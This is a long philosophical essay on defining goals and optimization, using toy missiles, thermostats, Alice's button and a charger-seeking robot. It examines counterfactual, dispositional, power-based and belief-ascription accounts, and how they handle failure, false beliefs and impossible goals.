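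Nagel's account includes systems that are still heading towards G, so it covers a missile that has not arrived yet, but not one that never will. Yet when he described the water in the blood, he wrote about what the kidneys, muscles and skin would have done if the blood had contained more or less of it. *Teleology* takes this as a hint that if something stops a body from regulating its water, what its organs would otherwise have done might still determine what the goal was.

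### The problem of failure

Tugby calls the whole difficulty "the problem of failure" and thinks counterfactuals give accounts like Nagel's their best chance of solving it. For instance, in one of Scheffler's examples, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, which never opens. We can still say that the dog would have gone out if the door had opened, so going out is its goal.

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield worked out a more general version on Braithwaite's behalf in 1976, although he did not hold such a theory himself. In this version, the behaviour in a failed run had a goal if it would have reached that goal with the obstacles removed and conditions otherwise within the system's variancy. Without the gust, for example, a start 200 m to the right falls within the missile's variancy and leads to a hit.

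This formula does not refer to intentions or desires, so it keeps to the cyberneticists' aim of explaining goals in terms of behaviour. It also answers Scheffler's complaint that an observer can only go by past successes, because it may be true of a missile that has never flown that it would hit its target.

Tugby's objections come from a related debate about dispositions, such as fragility and solubility, which philosophers have also tried to define by what would happen under a stimulus. On the simplest definition, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. Other philosophers soon found counterexamples, and Tugby shows that critics of Nagel had already described very similar ones about goals.

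### Finkish and masked tendencies

A finkish disposition is one that would disappear just when somebody tested it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. No current would flow into the conductor, so by the simple definition the wire is not live, even though it is live until something touches it.

The missile that lost power after six steps becomes finkish if we change the reason for the loss. Suppose a faulty switch turns off the guidance whenever the error falls below 4 m. From 200 m, this missile follows the same path as the one whose power failed by chance, and it also ends 3.1 m off. But from any start at least 4 m off, it steers well until the switch turns off the guidance, and it always ends between 2 m and 4 m from the target. It hits only if it starts within 1 m, just like a missile with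 no guidance.

David Lewis's 1997 repair was to hold fixed whatever inside the object produces the response. The wire is live if current would flow provided that the wire kept its internal state for long enough. For the missile, the question is whether it would have hit if its guidance had kept working for all ten steps. It would have, both after the chance failure and with the faulty switch. The overcorrecting missile still fails this test, because we can only preserve what the missile already has, not give it a better correction strength.

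The repaired definition still needs to specify what to hold fixed. The faulty switch is also inside the missile, and if it is held fixed, the missile misses. Tugby recognizes that such details need settling but does not pursue them, because he thinks a different kind of case defeats the definition anyway.

Something outside an object can mask its disposition without changing the object. Alexander Bird's example is a pile of uranium above its critical mass, which is disposed to undergo a chain reaction. Boron rods pushed into the pile absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction, but the uranium is still disposed to react.

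The gust does the same to the missile. The missile keeps its power, fins and correction strength throughout the flight and still misses, so Lewis's repair cannot help. To get the right answer, we have to imagine the flight without the gust, which requires a general rule for what to leave out.

### Which conditions are suitable

The lack of such a rule is the most serious weakness of the dispositional reading. Nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance. But if an obstacle is anything that prevents a hit, then saying that the missile would hit without obstacles only means that it would hit unless something made it miss. Tugby points out that this is trivially true, and it is equally true of a brick.

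The same problem arises if we define suitable conditions as those in which the system succeeds. An unguided missile that starts 200 m to the right will hit if a wind happens to blow it 20 m to the left at every step. Because it succeeds in that wind, it would count as having a tendency to hit.

Replacing "suitable" with "ideal" does not help, as *Teleology* shows with a variation on the dog in the cave. Suppose it is freezing outside, and the dog would feel the cold and stay in if the door opened. A defender might say that such weather is not ideal, but we treat the cold as interference, rather than as evidence that the dog prefers the cave, only because we already think it wants to leave.

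These arguments defeat any account that selects the conditions by looking at the result. They are less effective if the conditions are written down beforehand. Suppose the test is still air, full power for ten steps and every start within 200 m. The crude missile passes and the unguided and overcorrecting missiles fail, so the test is not empty.

The test can also include cases with obstacles if it requires success in only a large enough share of all cases. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a definition of dispositions along these lines in 2008. Tugby considers it one of the more promising recent proposals, but says it has problems, including another worry about triviality.

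The following table applies the idea to three missiles. It assumes that starting points are spread evenly over the 400 m and that each flight has one steady gust, which is equally likely to blow in either direction and to have any strength up to the limit.

| Share of flights that hit | Still air | Gusts up to 0.5 m per step | Gusts up to 2 m per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction strength 0.5 | 100% | 95% | 25% |
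| No guidance | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Correction strength 2.2 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The guided missile does far better than the others in all three kinds of weather, which supports the claim that it has a tendency they lack. But if a tendency requires success in most cases, the missile loses its tendency when it is moved from a calm region to a windy one, even though nothing inside it changes.

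Even the comparison between missiles depends on including a reasonably wide range of conditions. If the only condition is a constant gust of 2 m per step to the right, the guided missile never hits. The unguided one does slightly better, because the gust carries it onto the target if it starts between 19 m and 21 m to the left.

Writing the test in advance also takes some knowledge of the system. Still air seems a fair condition for testing a missile. A vacuum has no gusts either, but the missile would miss there because its fins would have nothing to push against. We know to choose still air because we know how fins work, but somebody testing an unfamiliar machine might choose the equivalent of a vacuum and wrongly conclude that the machine had no tendency.

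### Powers in place of counterfactuals

Tugby thinks that counterfactual definitions get the explanation backwards, though he does not claim to have proved that such a definition is impossible. Something has to make it true that the dog would have gone out if the door had opened, and the natural answer is that the dog wanted to go out. But if a theory defines the dog's goal by that counterfactual, this answer is circular.

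Tugby instead treats goal-directedness as a power, a real property that cannot be reduced to facts about what would happen. The counterfactuals are true because the system has the power. A power is directed at a type of outcome even if that outcome never occurs, just as salt is soluble even if it never gets wet. Some powers are goal-directed because they are plastic and persistent, so Tugby keeps the cyberneticists' description of such systems but rejects their definition.

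This view can account for failure. Tugby borrows the philosopher Nick Kroll's principle that a process directed at an end would reach that end if it continued without interruption. The missile in the gust has the power to hit its target and is exercising that power, but the gust interferes.

The view is less helpful to an investigator trying to find out what a system's goal is. "Interruption" is no easier to define than "obstacle". Tugby can answer that he isn't using the term to define anything, and that what a system would do is only a symptom of its powers. But the investigator has only symptoms as evidence, and still has to decide which tests would reveal them.

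*Teleology* allows a power to fail regularly, even when the cause is inside the system, as with a bird of prey that consistently fails to kill its prey. One could therefore say either that the overcorrecting missile has the power to hit its target but its own excessive corrections mask it, or that its only power is to swing further and further off course. The theory gives no way to choose between these descriptions, and the missile would behave the same way in either case.

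Impossible goals are also hard to account for, because it is odd to speak of a power to do what cannot be done. *Teleology* discusses a man who tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Tugby answers that types of outcome exist as abstract objects even if physics rules out any instance of them, so the man's behaviour can still be directed at one. He doubts that this works for logically impossible goals, such as proving a false mathematical conjecture.

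### When the obstacle is part of the system

All these accounts distinguish the missile from its circumstances and depend on what it would do in better ones. Flint's definition makes that harder because it applies to a physically closed system. The air is part of that system, so a gust does not come from outside it.

Suppose two sealed regions are identical except that a constant wind in one of them pushes the missile 2 m per step. In the still region, the missile ends within 1 m of the target from every start within 200 m. In the windy region, it ends about 4 m to the right of the target, just as reliably. On Flint's definition, both regions are optimizing systems, but they have different target sets even though their missiles could be exact copies.

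Flint's own example of a ball in a valley has the same feature. If someone puts a barrier across the slope while the ball is rolling, the barrier is a perturbation, and the ball cannot get past it without the robot. If the barrier was there from the start, the ball rolls down and comes to rest against it. Flint takes the targets to be the low points where the ball can settle, and he allows a valley to have several. The spot where the ball rests against the barrier is now one of them, so the ball reaches a target from everywhere in the valley, and the description no longer shows the barrier as an obstacle.

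A gust can be anything between a brief perturbation and a permanent feature of the system. If the 2 m gust blows for the first seven steps and then stops, a missile that started 200 m to the right still hits, about 0.7 m from the centre. If the gust lasts eight steps, the missile misses, landing about 1.2 m from the centre, just outside the target. Flint gives no rule for when a long disturbance becomes part of how the system works.

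The choice can change the verdict even when the physical facts are the same. One way to describe the windy region is to put the wind into the rule that gives the next error:

x_next = 0.5x + 2

No start within 200 m then leads to a hit, so the system does not optimize for hitting. Another way is to make the wind's strength w part of the system's state, alongside the error:

x_next = 0.5x + w

Here the wind w stays constant during a flight but can differ between flights. The basin now includes every start within 200 m where the wind is at most about 0.4 m per step. Under this description the system does optimize for hitting the target, and the failed flight began outside the basin.

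Flint says that an optimizing system "dies" when it leaves its basin. The word suits the missile that lost power, since it will never correct its course again, but it seems wrong for the missile in the wind, which keeps correcting its course and will still hit if the wind drops soon enough.

### Flint's possible replies

Flint could accept the different verdicts. The windy region does tend towards a missile passing 4 m to the right, and he has never claimed to say what a single part is optimizing for. This position is consistent, and he would not have to say which conditions are suitable. But the crew of the target ship need to know that the missile will hit them when the wind drops, and they cannot learn this from a description of the windy region as it stands.

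He could instead move the system's boundary to include the missile and the ship but not the air. The wind then becomes a perturbation from outside, and the missile keeps its tendency in both regions. However, the smaller system is not closed, because air pushes on the missile throughout its flight. The missile also needs the air to steer, so the air is not only an obstacle.

The freedom to move the boundary also allows too much, because an observer can fit the same situation to conflicting targets. One commenter on Flint's essay considered a satellite with thrusters that hold it in its orbit. If the target is that orbit, the thrusters are part of the optimizing system and atmospheric drag is a perturbation, but if the target is wreckage on the Earth's surface, these roles are reversed. An observer who draws the boundary to suit a target must already know the target, and so cannot use the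 boundary to discover it.

The most promising reply is to judge the missile by how it affects many closed systems. Another commenter proposed that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns that environment into an optimizing system for the task's target. Flint answered that it is also important that the object does this in a reasonably broad range of environments. Adding the crude missile to still air, or to a light wind in either direction, produces a system that tends towards a hit, while adding the overcorrecting missile does not. The crude missile therefore counts as solving the task, and this classification doesn't change when it flies into a strong wind.

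This reply requires Flint to single out the missile as the engine. He declined to do this for optimizing systems in general because a tree has no separate engine, but it is a small concession for missiles and robots, and he already has a measure, "duality", of how far a system divides into an engine and an object. He must still choose the range of environments, and that choice matters just as much for an AI system that only a safeguard holds back. The crude missile has no tendency to hit if every environment in the range has a 2 m wind blowing to the right. If they all have still air, it does have that tendency, but so does a missile that the lightest breeze could blow off course.

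## An agent with false beliefs

False information can make a missile steer itself off target very reliably, whereas a gust pushes it off course. The misinformed missile settles on the same line from every starting point and returns to that line after a push, so it satisfies a convergence-based definition of optimization, but for the wrong target set.

### A biased sensor

Suppose the crude missile with a correction strength of 0.5 has a sensor that reads 10 m too high. When the missile is exactly on line, the sensor shows an error of 10 m to the right. The guidance removes half of the error that the sensor shows:

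x_next = x − 0.5(x + 10) = 0.5x − 5

The corrections now stop when the missile is 10 m to the left of the correct line, because the sensor reads zero there. A missile that starts 200 m to the right is 3.1 m off after four steps. It crosses the line on the fifth step and then steers further from the ship, finishing 9.8 m to the left. A missile that starts exactly on the line steers off it and ends in almost the same place as the first.

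From every start within 200 m, the missile ends between 9.8 m and 10.2 m to the left. Even if a gust after the third step throws it to 60 m on the right, it finishes about 9.5 m to the left. The missile therefore meets the strict reading of Flint's definition if the target set is everything between 9 m and 11 m to the left. If the target is the ship, it misses from every start, so it does worse than an unguided missile.

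Flint could accept this, as he accepts the similar result for the robot whose reversed sign sends the ball uphill. But that robot responds wrongly to accurate information, whereas the biased missile does what an accurate one would do with the same readings.

The same equation describes two other missiles, both with accurate sensors. One follows a decoy floating 10 m to the left of the ship. The other follows the ship, but wind pushes it 5 m to the left at every step. From the same starting point, all three missiles fly the same path. Raising the correction strength to 0.8 would make the missile in the wind settle 6.25 m to the left of the ship instead of 10 m. The missile with the biased sensor and the one following the decoy would still settle at 10 m, and their paths would match each other at any correction strength.

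The dispositional reading treats the three missiles differently. Two of them would hit if there were no wind or decoy. The biased missile would miss even in still air with no decoys, and Lewis's repair doesn't help, because the bias is inside the missile and the repair holds it fixed. We could add an accurate sensor to the list of suitable conditions, but then it is hard to say why we shouldn't also add a sensible correction strength, which would let the overcorrecting missile qualify too.

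### A thermostat with a faulty thermometer

Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on whenever its thermometer reads below 20 degrees, but the thermometer reads 3 degrees too low, so the room settles at 23 degrees. We can describe the thermostat as misinformed and aiming for 20, or as well informed and aiming for 23. We can infer only the sum of the goal and the error from the room's temperature, so a goal of 21 with an error of 2 would fit just as well.

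A commenter on Flint's essay noticed that changing a system's target and changing its beliefs are interchangeable in practice. Someone who wants a warmer house can turn up the thermostat's dial or make its thermometer read too low.

Replacing the thermometer with an accurate one would not show whether the thermostat was aiming for 20 or 23. The room would then settle at 20, which is consistent with both aims. If the thermostat was aiming for 20, the new thermometer has corrected an error. If it was aiming for 23, it had been treating a reading of 20 as a sign that the room was at 23, and the accurate thermometer now misleads it.

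Most people would choose 20 because that is the number on the dial, but the dial is only evidence of what a person wanted. An owner who likes 23 degrees and knows about the fault will set the dial to 20, and then nobody is misinformed. A sealed thermostat with no dial would not provide even this evidence.

### The Go player and Alice's button

It may not matter much which description of a thermostat we choose, but we usually think that one description of a person is right. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan imagines playing the board game Go well, thinking through possible moves and choosing those most likely to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly, dies or vanishes. Filan bases the case on thought experiments in which somebody freely does what a hidden device would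 otherwise have forced them to do.

He is criticizing definitions on which a system optimizes for a result if that result is better achieved with the system intact than with it gone or its parts scrambled. Filan's capped bottle of water had already shown that such definitions include too much, and the Go player shows that they also exclude clear cases of optimizing. Suppose Filan would win 70% of the time and Shin 99%. Removing Filan would then improve his side's chances, so on these definitions he is optimizing to lose.

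Filan thinks that Flint's definition handles the case correctly, though perhaps only if his opponent is a weaker player. A closed room containing the two players, the board and Shin does tend towards a win for Filan's side. But if Filan tried to lose, Shin would take over and the room would tend towards a win even more strongly. The case is therefore not a counterexample to Flint's definition, but the definition doesn't establish what Filan himself is trying to do.

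A commenter replied that keeping Shin out of the game is a shortcoming in Filan's optimization if he only wants his side to win, but that he might instead want to win by himself or to have fun. To stop observers from inventing a goal for every action, the commenter would require the goals they ascribe to be simple, as Vanessa Kosoy does in her own measure. The commenter admitted that this approach has trouble with mistakes. Filan makes one when he doesn't let Shin play because he doesn't know that Shin is there.

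The commenter illustrates this difficulty with Alice, who has lived all her life in a room with a single button. People outside have told her that pressing it creates nice paintings, and they have given her exhaustive proof. The proof is a hoax, and the button destroys paintings. Alice likes paintings, so she presses it regularly.

More paintings would survive if Alice vanished, so the definitions Filan criticizes imply that she is optimizing for their destruction. According to the commenter, a naive use of Kosoy's measure gives the same result. On Flint's definition, Alice, the button and the gallery together tend towards an empty gallery, and if somebody hangs new paintings, Alice soon destroys those too.

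| Definition | Go player | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the result with what would happen without the person | Wrongly implies that he is optimizing to lose | Wrongly implies that she is optimizing to destroy paintings |
| Flint's definition, applied to the whole system | The room tends towards a win | The system tends towards an empty gallery, which is true but misleading about Alice |
| Ask what the person would add to many different systems | He adds wins against weaker opponents | Depends on what the button does in those systems |

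### Judging an agent by worlds that fit its evidence

The commenter considers two repairs. One is to judge Alice across all the worlds that fit her evidence. When people offer such thorough proof that a button creates paintings, it usually does. Suppose each press creates one painting in 95% of those worlds and destroys one in the rest. A press then adds 0.9 paintings on average, so Alice counts as working to produce paintings.

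This repair can also handle the missile with the biased sensor. If most sensors are accurate, then in most worlds where a sensor shows the same readings, the missile's steering leads to a hit. But we have to treat the sensor as part of the missile's surroundings. If it counts as part of the missile, the bias is present in every world we consider.

Choosing the probabilities is difficult. If hoaxes were so common that the button destroyed paintings in 60% of the worlds that fit Alice's evidence, each press would remove 0.2 paintings on average. Alice would then count as working to destroy paintings, although nothing about her would have changed.

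Using the same probabilities for everybody can also make an agent seem not to care about something it values. Suppose a second woman in the same situation also loves paintings, but thinks the people outside are almost certainly lying, so she never presses the button. If we judge her by assuming a 95% chance that the button creates paintings, she seems not to care about them, although she is doing her best to protect them. The commenter says that any agent will look silly to us if its prior (the probabilities it starts with before seeing any evidence) differs from ours.

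### Judging an agent by its own beliefs

The other repair uses the agent's own probabilities. Alice is nearly certain that the button creates paintings, so pressing it counts as pursuing them. The second woman is nearly certain that it destroys paintings, so for her, leaving it alone counts as pursuing them. This repair gives the right answer for both women, however common hoaxes are.

To use this repair, we have to know what the agent believes. Alice's behaviour alone leaves two possibilities:

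| | Believes the button creates paintings | Believes the button destroys paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Wants more paintings | presses | does not press |
| Wants fewer paintings | does not press | presses |

We could ask Alice which is true, but for physical systems in general, we would have to work out which internal states represent which features of the world. The commenter calls this "ontology identification" and considers it the core problem.

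The biased missile shows why this is hard. When it is 10 m to the left, its memory holds an error of 0. We would naturally interpret this as a false belief that the missile is on line for the ship, but we could also interpret it as a true belief that the missile is on line for a point 10 m to the left of the ship. The stored number and the corrections that follow from it are the same under both interpretations.

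### Ascribing beliefs and goals together

Beliefs and goals are hard to identify separately, so another approach is to ascribe them together and check whether they are consistent with each other. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do this for a machine with inputs, an internal state and outputs that depend only on that state. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a decision problem in which rewards depend on the decision-maker's actions and on a state of the world that it can observe only indirectly.

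An interpretation assigns each internal state m a set of probabilities over the hidden states, written ψ(m). The machine solves the POMDP under that interpretation if:

1. whenever an input that is possible in the POMDP takes the machine from m to m′, ψ(m′) is the result of updating ψ(m) on that input by Bayes' rule;
2. the machine's output in state m is π*(ψ(m)), the best action for a decision-maker with those probabilities.

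Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine together with the POMDP an agent. The POMDP's hidden states and rewards need to exist only in the interpretation, so the machine's beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct. They contrast this with the original work on the free energy principle, a theory used mainly in neuroscience. That work also treats internal states as beliefs, but it derives the system's model from the system's actual surroundings, so the model cannot differ from them.

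Suppose a machine takes Alice's place. Every morning a lamp in the room shows green or red. The machine keeps a count that starts at 0, rises by one for green and falls by one for red. It presses the button on days when the count is above 0.

We can interpret a green lamp as evidence that the button creates paintings. Suppose the lamp has a 90% chance of being green each day if the button creates paintings, and a 10% chance if it destroys them. If the odds start even, one green lamp makes them 9 to 1, a second makes them 81 to 1, and each red lamp cancels one green. Let the reward be 1 for creating a painting, −1 for destroying one and 0 for leaving the button alone. Pressing is then the best action exactly when the count is above 0, and both conditions hold. We can therefore treat the machine as wanting paintings, even if hoaxers have rigged the lamp to be green every day and the button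 destroys paintings.

But we could swap "creates" and "destroys" throughout. A green lamp would then be evidence that the button destroys paintings, and the machine would earn rewards for destroying them. This interpretation is just as consistent, but under it the machine is well informed and its goal is to destroy paintings, rather than being misinformed with the goal of creating them.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, ignoring its internal states. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They combine the system's supposed goal and surroundings in a "teleo-environment", which receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings, along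 with a success signal that the system cannot see. An observer may ascribe a teleo-environment to a system if no other behaviour would give a better chance of succeeding there at least once. The test is therefore still about reaching a target, but only in the world that the system supposedly believes in.

One of their examples shows how an observer could wrongly conclude that a system is misinformed. The system has two steps and needs to succeed at least once. If it succeeds on the first step, it enters environment X. If it fails, it enters environment Y. It cannot sense which one it is in, and on the second step it can succeed only by taking action A in X or action B in Y. Even if it enters X 90% of the time, it should always take action B, because in X it has already succeeded. If B always works in Y, choosing B guarantees at least one success, while choosing A leaves the chance at 90%.

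This system acts as if it were certain of being in Y, although it is in X nine times out of ten. Acting this way serves its goal perfectly well, but an observer who wrongly assumed that it wanted as many successes as possible would say it had a false belief.

McGregor and colleagues also present a theorem from the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). For every deterministic system, meaning one whose behaviour involves no randomness, there is a teleo-environment in which that behaviour is the single best one. We only have to suppose that the system believes any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of success. Even a brick meets this condition if we suppose it believes that moving would do so.

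Optimal behaviour under some combination of beliefs and goals therefore does not distinguish agents from anything else. McGregor and colleagues see it as a strength that observers can choose among many ascriptions, but acknowledge that their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which are better or more natural.

### Goals, errors and simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring simple explanations is not enough to exclude strange beliefs like the brick's. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer what the person values.

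In their model, the person has a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. The observer knows only the behaviour π and must find a planner and a reward function such that

p(R) = π

Without further assumptions, every reward function fits the person's policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. Watching the person for longer can't help, since the observer already knows everything the person would do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related result that, whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

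They then measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The planner and reward function together cannot be much simpler than π, because applying one to the other produces π. Three odd pairs come close to this minimum:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
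- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

A realistic account is longer because it has to describe the person's particular values and mistakes. For example, describing the thermostat as aiming for 23 degrees takes one number, while describing it as aiming for 20 with a thermometer that reads 3 degrees low takes two. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the account without a mistake, even if the mistake is real.

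Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any realistic pair has an opposite that is about as simple. We construct it by reversing the sign of the reward function and using a planner that reverses it back before acting. The opposite of the deceived Alice hates paintings, believes that the button creates them, and always acts against her own wishes, so she presses the button just as often.

These arguments are not complete proofs. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call their main propositions semi-formal and limit them to "reasonable" languages.

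Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs some "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one method that learns the planner by assuming, among other things, that it is close to rational. Because the method relies on such assumptions, it is consistent with their result.

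The later theorem by McGregor and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour, they note, take the agent's surroundings as known. Their framework lets the supposed surroundings vary along with the goal, so even more explanations fit the same behaviour. Evidence from inside the system could rule some of them out, but the lamp machine still has two opposite interpretations for someone who knows its internal workings completely.

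### What makes something a mistake

One possible extra assumption is a standard for which actions are correct. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) look for such a standard in biology. They argue that an organism's actions respond to markers for the things that matter to it, rather than to the things themselves. For instance, platelets, the blood cells that help form clots, have no receptors for injury. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that injuries expose. If platelets meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery, they start a clot that can block the artery, even though there is no injury.

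Hill and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. The platelets in the artery make the first kind, because they respond to a marker that normally indicates an injury but here comes from something else. The missile that follows a decoy makes the same kind of mistake. In the second kind, an organism responds to a variation that isn't an accurate marker even under normal conditions. The biased sensor is closer to this, because a reading of zero does not mean that the missile is on line, even when there are no decoys.

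A similar problem arose for Nagel's account of goals. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells with the same mechanisms it uses against infections. The philosophers Matthen and Levy objected in 1984 that Nagel would have to call the destruction of the body the goal of this behaviour. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents. The attack is misdirected because the immune system cannot distinguish the markers on the body's cells from those of an infection. By the same reasoning, the biased missile is still aiming at the ship.

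This reply depends on knowing the immune system's goal before calling the attack a mistake. Hill and colleagues base their standard on effective action in the environment, especially action that keeps an organism alive. They stress that one cannot tell which responses are correct from a physical description of the markers. A tiny difference between two markers can be fatal, while a large one may not matter. Which responses are correct can also change with the circumstances. If clots became unusually dangerous, a weaker response to injury could become an advantage.

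Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also hold that explanations in terms of goals must allow for error, but they base the standard for error on how an organism maintains itself. On their account, the heart's function is to pump blood because the other organs rely on it to keep going. They reject the view, held by many philosophers, that a trait's function is what it did in the past that led natural selection to preserve it. When they extend their account to behaviour, they look for error in failures of coordination among an organism's goals and habits.

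None of these standards easily applies to a missile or a thermostat, because neither maintains itself or is a product of natural selection. The designer's intentions are an unreliable substitute because, as Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out, a weapon can work against them. Survival doesn't help much with Alice either, since she would live just as long without paintings. The relevant standard for her is what she wants, which is what we were trying to infer.

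A system's response to new information can be a clue to what its target is. Hill and colleagues describe a worm, *C. elegans*, that approaches certain harmful bacteria because they smell like food. After some experience of them, the worms learn to avoid the smell. If the harmful bacteria themselves had been the target, the worms would have had no obvious reason to stop approaching them. Similarly, Alice would presumably stop pressing the button if somebody showed her the empty gallery, while a person who wanted the paintings gone would keep pressing it.

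Such a change is not conclusive evidence of a mistake, because Armstrong and Mindermann's odd planners could also produce it. This evidence is available only for systems that can learn. The biased missile cannot learn, so it will pass 10 m to the left of the ship on every flight.

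## A planner that never succeeds

The biased missile follows a fixed rule and never compares alternatives. A program that compares many plans and carries out the best one looks much more like something with a goal, even if it never reaches that goal.

Suppose such a program controls a robot in a square room of 25 tiles, with a charger on the middle tile. A plan is a list of four commands, each either east, north, south, stay or west, so there are 5⁴ = 625 plans. The program goes through them in alphabetical order and uses a map of the room to predict where each one would take the robot. A plan scores 1 if it ends on the charger and 0 if it doesn't. The program keeps the best plan so far and replaces it only if a later one scores higher. After checking every plan, it sends the one it kept to the motors and starts again.

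From a corner, the charger is two tiles away in each of two directions, and six of the 625 plans reach it. In an ordinary room, the robot reaches the charger within four moves from any of the 25 tiles, and it returns if somebody carries it back to a corner. With the charger's tile as the target set, the robot meets even the strict reading of Flint's definition.

Dovetail argues in an undated note, *Unsuccessful agents*, that being an agent is a matter of structure, so an agent can be in an environment where it cannot optimize anything. Dovetail thinks a working utility maximizer, a program that chooses whatever scores highest on its values, should still count as an agent there, although some researchers would find an "unsuccessful agent" contradictory. The note lists four such environments, and we can build each of them around the robot.

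### Four environments

If someone cuts the wires to the robot's sensors and motors, the program still compares 625 plans from the last position it recorded, but the robot stays where it is. Under the dispositional reading, the program can still count as optimizing, because the robot would have reached the charger with its wires attached.

This answer works because the wires used to connect the program to a particular body. If the program never had a body, someone has to decide which command produces which movement. There are 120 ways to match five commands to five movements, and only one takes the robot to the charger from every tile within four moves. Choosing that one because it works is no more justified than choosing a wind that blows an unguided missile onto its target.

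**Blindness to what matters.** Now suppose the charger can be on any tile, and the robot's sensors detect walls and furniture but neither the charger nor the state of the battery. The program has no false beliefs, since it correctly gives each tile a 4% chance of holding the charger. Every plan is equally good, so it always picks the first one, east four times. The robot drives to the east wall and stays there, while the charger is somewhere else.

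The robot would succeed if the charger were at that spot, but a toy car that only drives east could succeed in the same way. In a better counterfactual, the charger has a lamp on it. The robot could then find the charger from anywhere if its program already treats lamps as a sign of chargers. If it doesn't, someone would have to add code or a new sensor, which is like giving the overcorrecting missile a better correction strength.

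**A world the models cannot represent.** Suppose the program can represent only rooms in which a command always has the same effect. In the actual room, hidden rollers reverse any command that repeats the previous one. From the south-west corner, the program picks east, east, north, north, the first of the six plans that should work. The robot goes one tile east and back, then one tile north and back. No map the program can form would explain this result, so it picks the same plan again, even though alternating east and north would have reached the charger.

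A defender of the definition can point to counterfactual success here, because the same program succeeds in ordinary rooms. But if its maps covered only rooms unlike any real one, it would succeed only in imaginary worlds, and the defender would have to explain why success in those worlds counts.

**An adversary** works out the robot's goal and moves the charger to another tile whenever the robot is about to arrive. This is the easiest case for a target-based definition to handle, because without the adversary the robot succeeds from every tile, and nobody has to change its program or teach it anything.

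However, Flint's closed system includes the adversary. The room, robot and adversary together tend towards states in which the robot is not on the charger. That is true of 24 of the 25 positions the robot can have relative to the charger's tile, so the target set is almost as large as the basin, and the system as a whole hardly optimizes. Yet the adversary's actions reveal the robot's goal, because he would be locking the door instead if the robot's goal were to leave by it.

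Each of these ways of still counting the robot as an optimizer requires someone to choose a different environment. A critical review posted below *The ground of optimization* makes this choice part of the definition of an agent. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, which takes learning as well as optimization. The robot might qualify as an agent for a class of ordinary rooms, but we can't tell whether it does by observing it in only one.

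### A goal that nothing could attain

Changing the environment does not help if the goal is impossible. Suppose a program searches for a way to draw, with compass and straightedge, a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Ferdinand von Lindemann's 1882 work on π implies that no finite sequence of steps can do this. The program tries longer and longer constructions, calculates the area each would produce, and draws the best one so far.

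For a circle with a radius of 1 m, one construction gives an area of 22/7 m², about 13 cm² too large. Another gives 355/113 m², about a quarter of a square millimetre too large. Later drawings come closer, but none is exact.

This program passes the "getting closer" test only because its score gives partial credit for near misses. If the goal stayed the same but an exact square scored 1 and anything else scored 0, every construction would score 0 and nothing would improve.

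The dispositional reading, on which the program would draw the square if the square could be drawn, fails too. On standard theories of counterfactuals, any statement that begins with an impossible supposition is trivially true, so it is equally true that a brick would square the circle if the circle could be squared. The case of the man in the dark room was easier to handle because we could describe a room with matches in it, whereas there is no consistent state in which the circle is squared.

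A defender can point out that the program succeeds at similar goals. If someone replaces π with 2 in its code, it soon draws a square with an area of 2 m², whose side is the diagonal of a 1 m square. Flint calls this kind of property retargetability: a tiny change produces an equally robust optimizing system with another target. The program's success with 2 is good evidence that its search works. But drawing a 2 m² square does not square the circle, and we know that the original target was π only because we have read the number in the code.

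### Success inside the computation

The robot with cut wires still finds a plan that would work according to its map. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) distinguishes this kind of success from success in the world. A system can be an optimizer because it solves a computational optimization problem, or because it pushes its environment in a certain direction.

One of Skalse's examples is a linear program solver, which finds the largest value of a quantity such as profit within limits such as labour and materials. If someone connects its output to a simulated world, we have no reason to expect that world to move in any particular direction, unless the connection is unusually clever. His opposite example is a simple tabular reinforcement learner, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation and adjusts the entries according to the rewards it receives. It comes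 to push its environment in a consistent direction, but Skalse says it runs no optimization algorithm internally.

| | Pushes its environment towards a target | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Solves an optimization problem internally | the robot in an ordinary room | a linear program solver; the robot with cut wires |
| Does not | a tabular reinforcement learner; the crude missile | a brick |

Flint's definition can also apply to the inside of a computer. When he discusses gradient descent, the procedure behind his square-root program, he takes the computer as the physical system. The target set consists of the states in which a certain memory cell holds the right answer. The robot's program also has a memory cell that holds the best plan so far. If someone overwrites it with a useless plan, the search replaces that plan when it next finds a better one.

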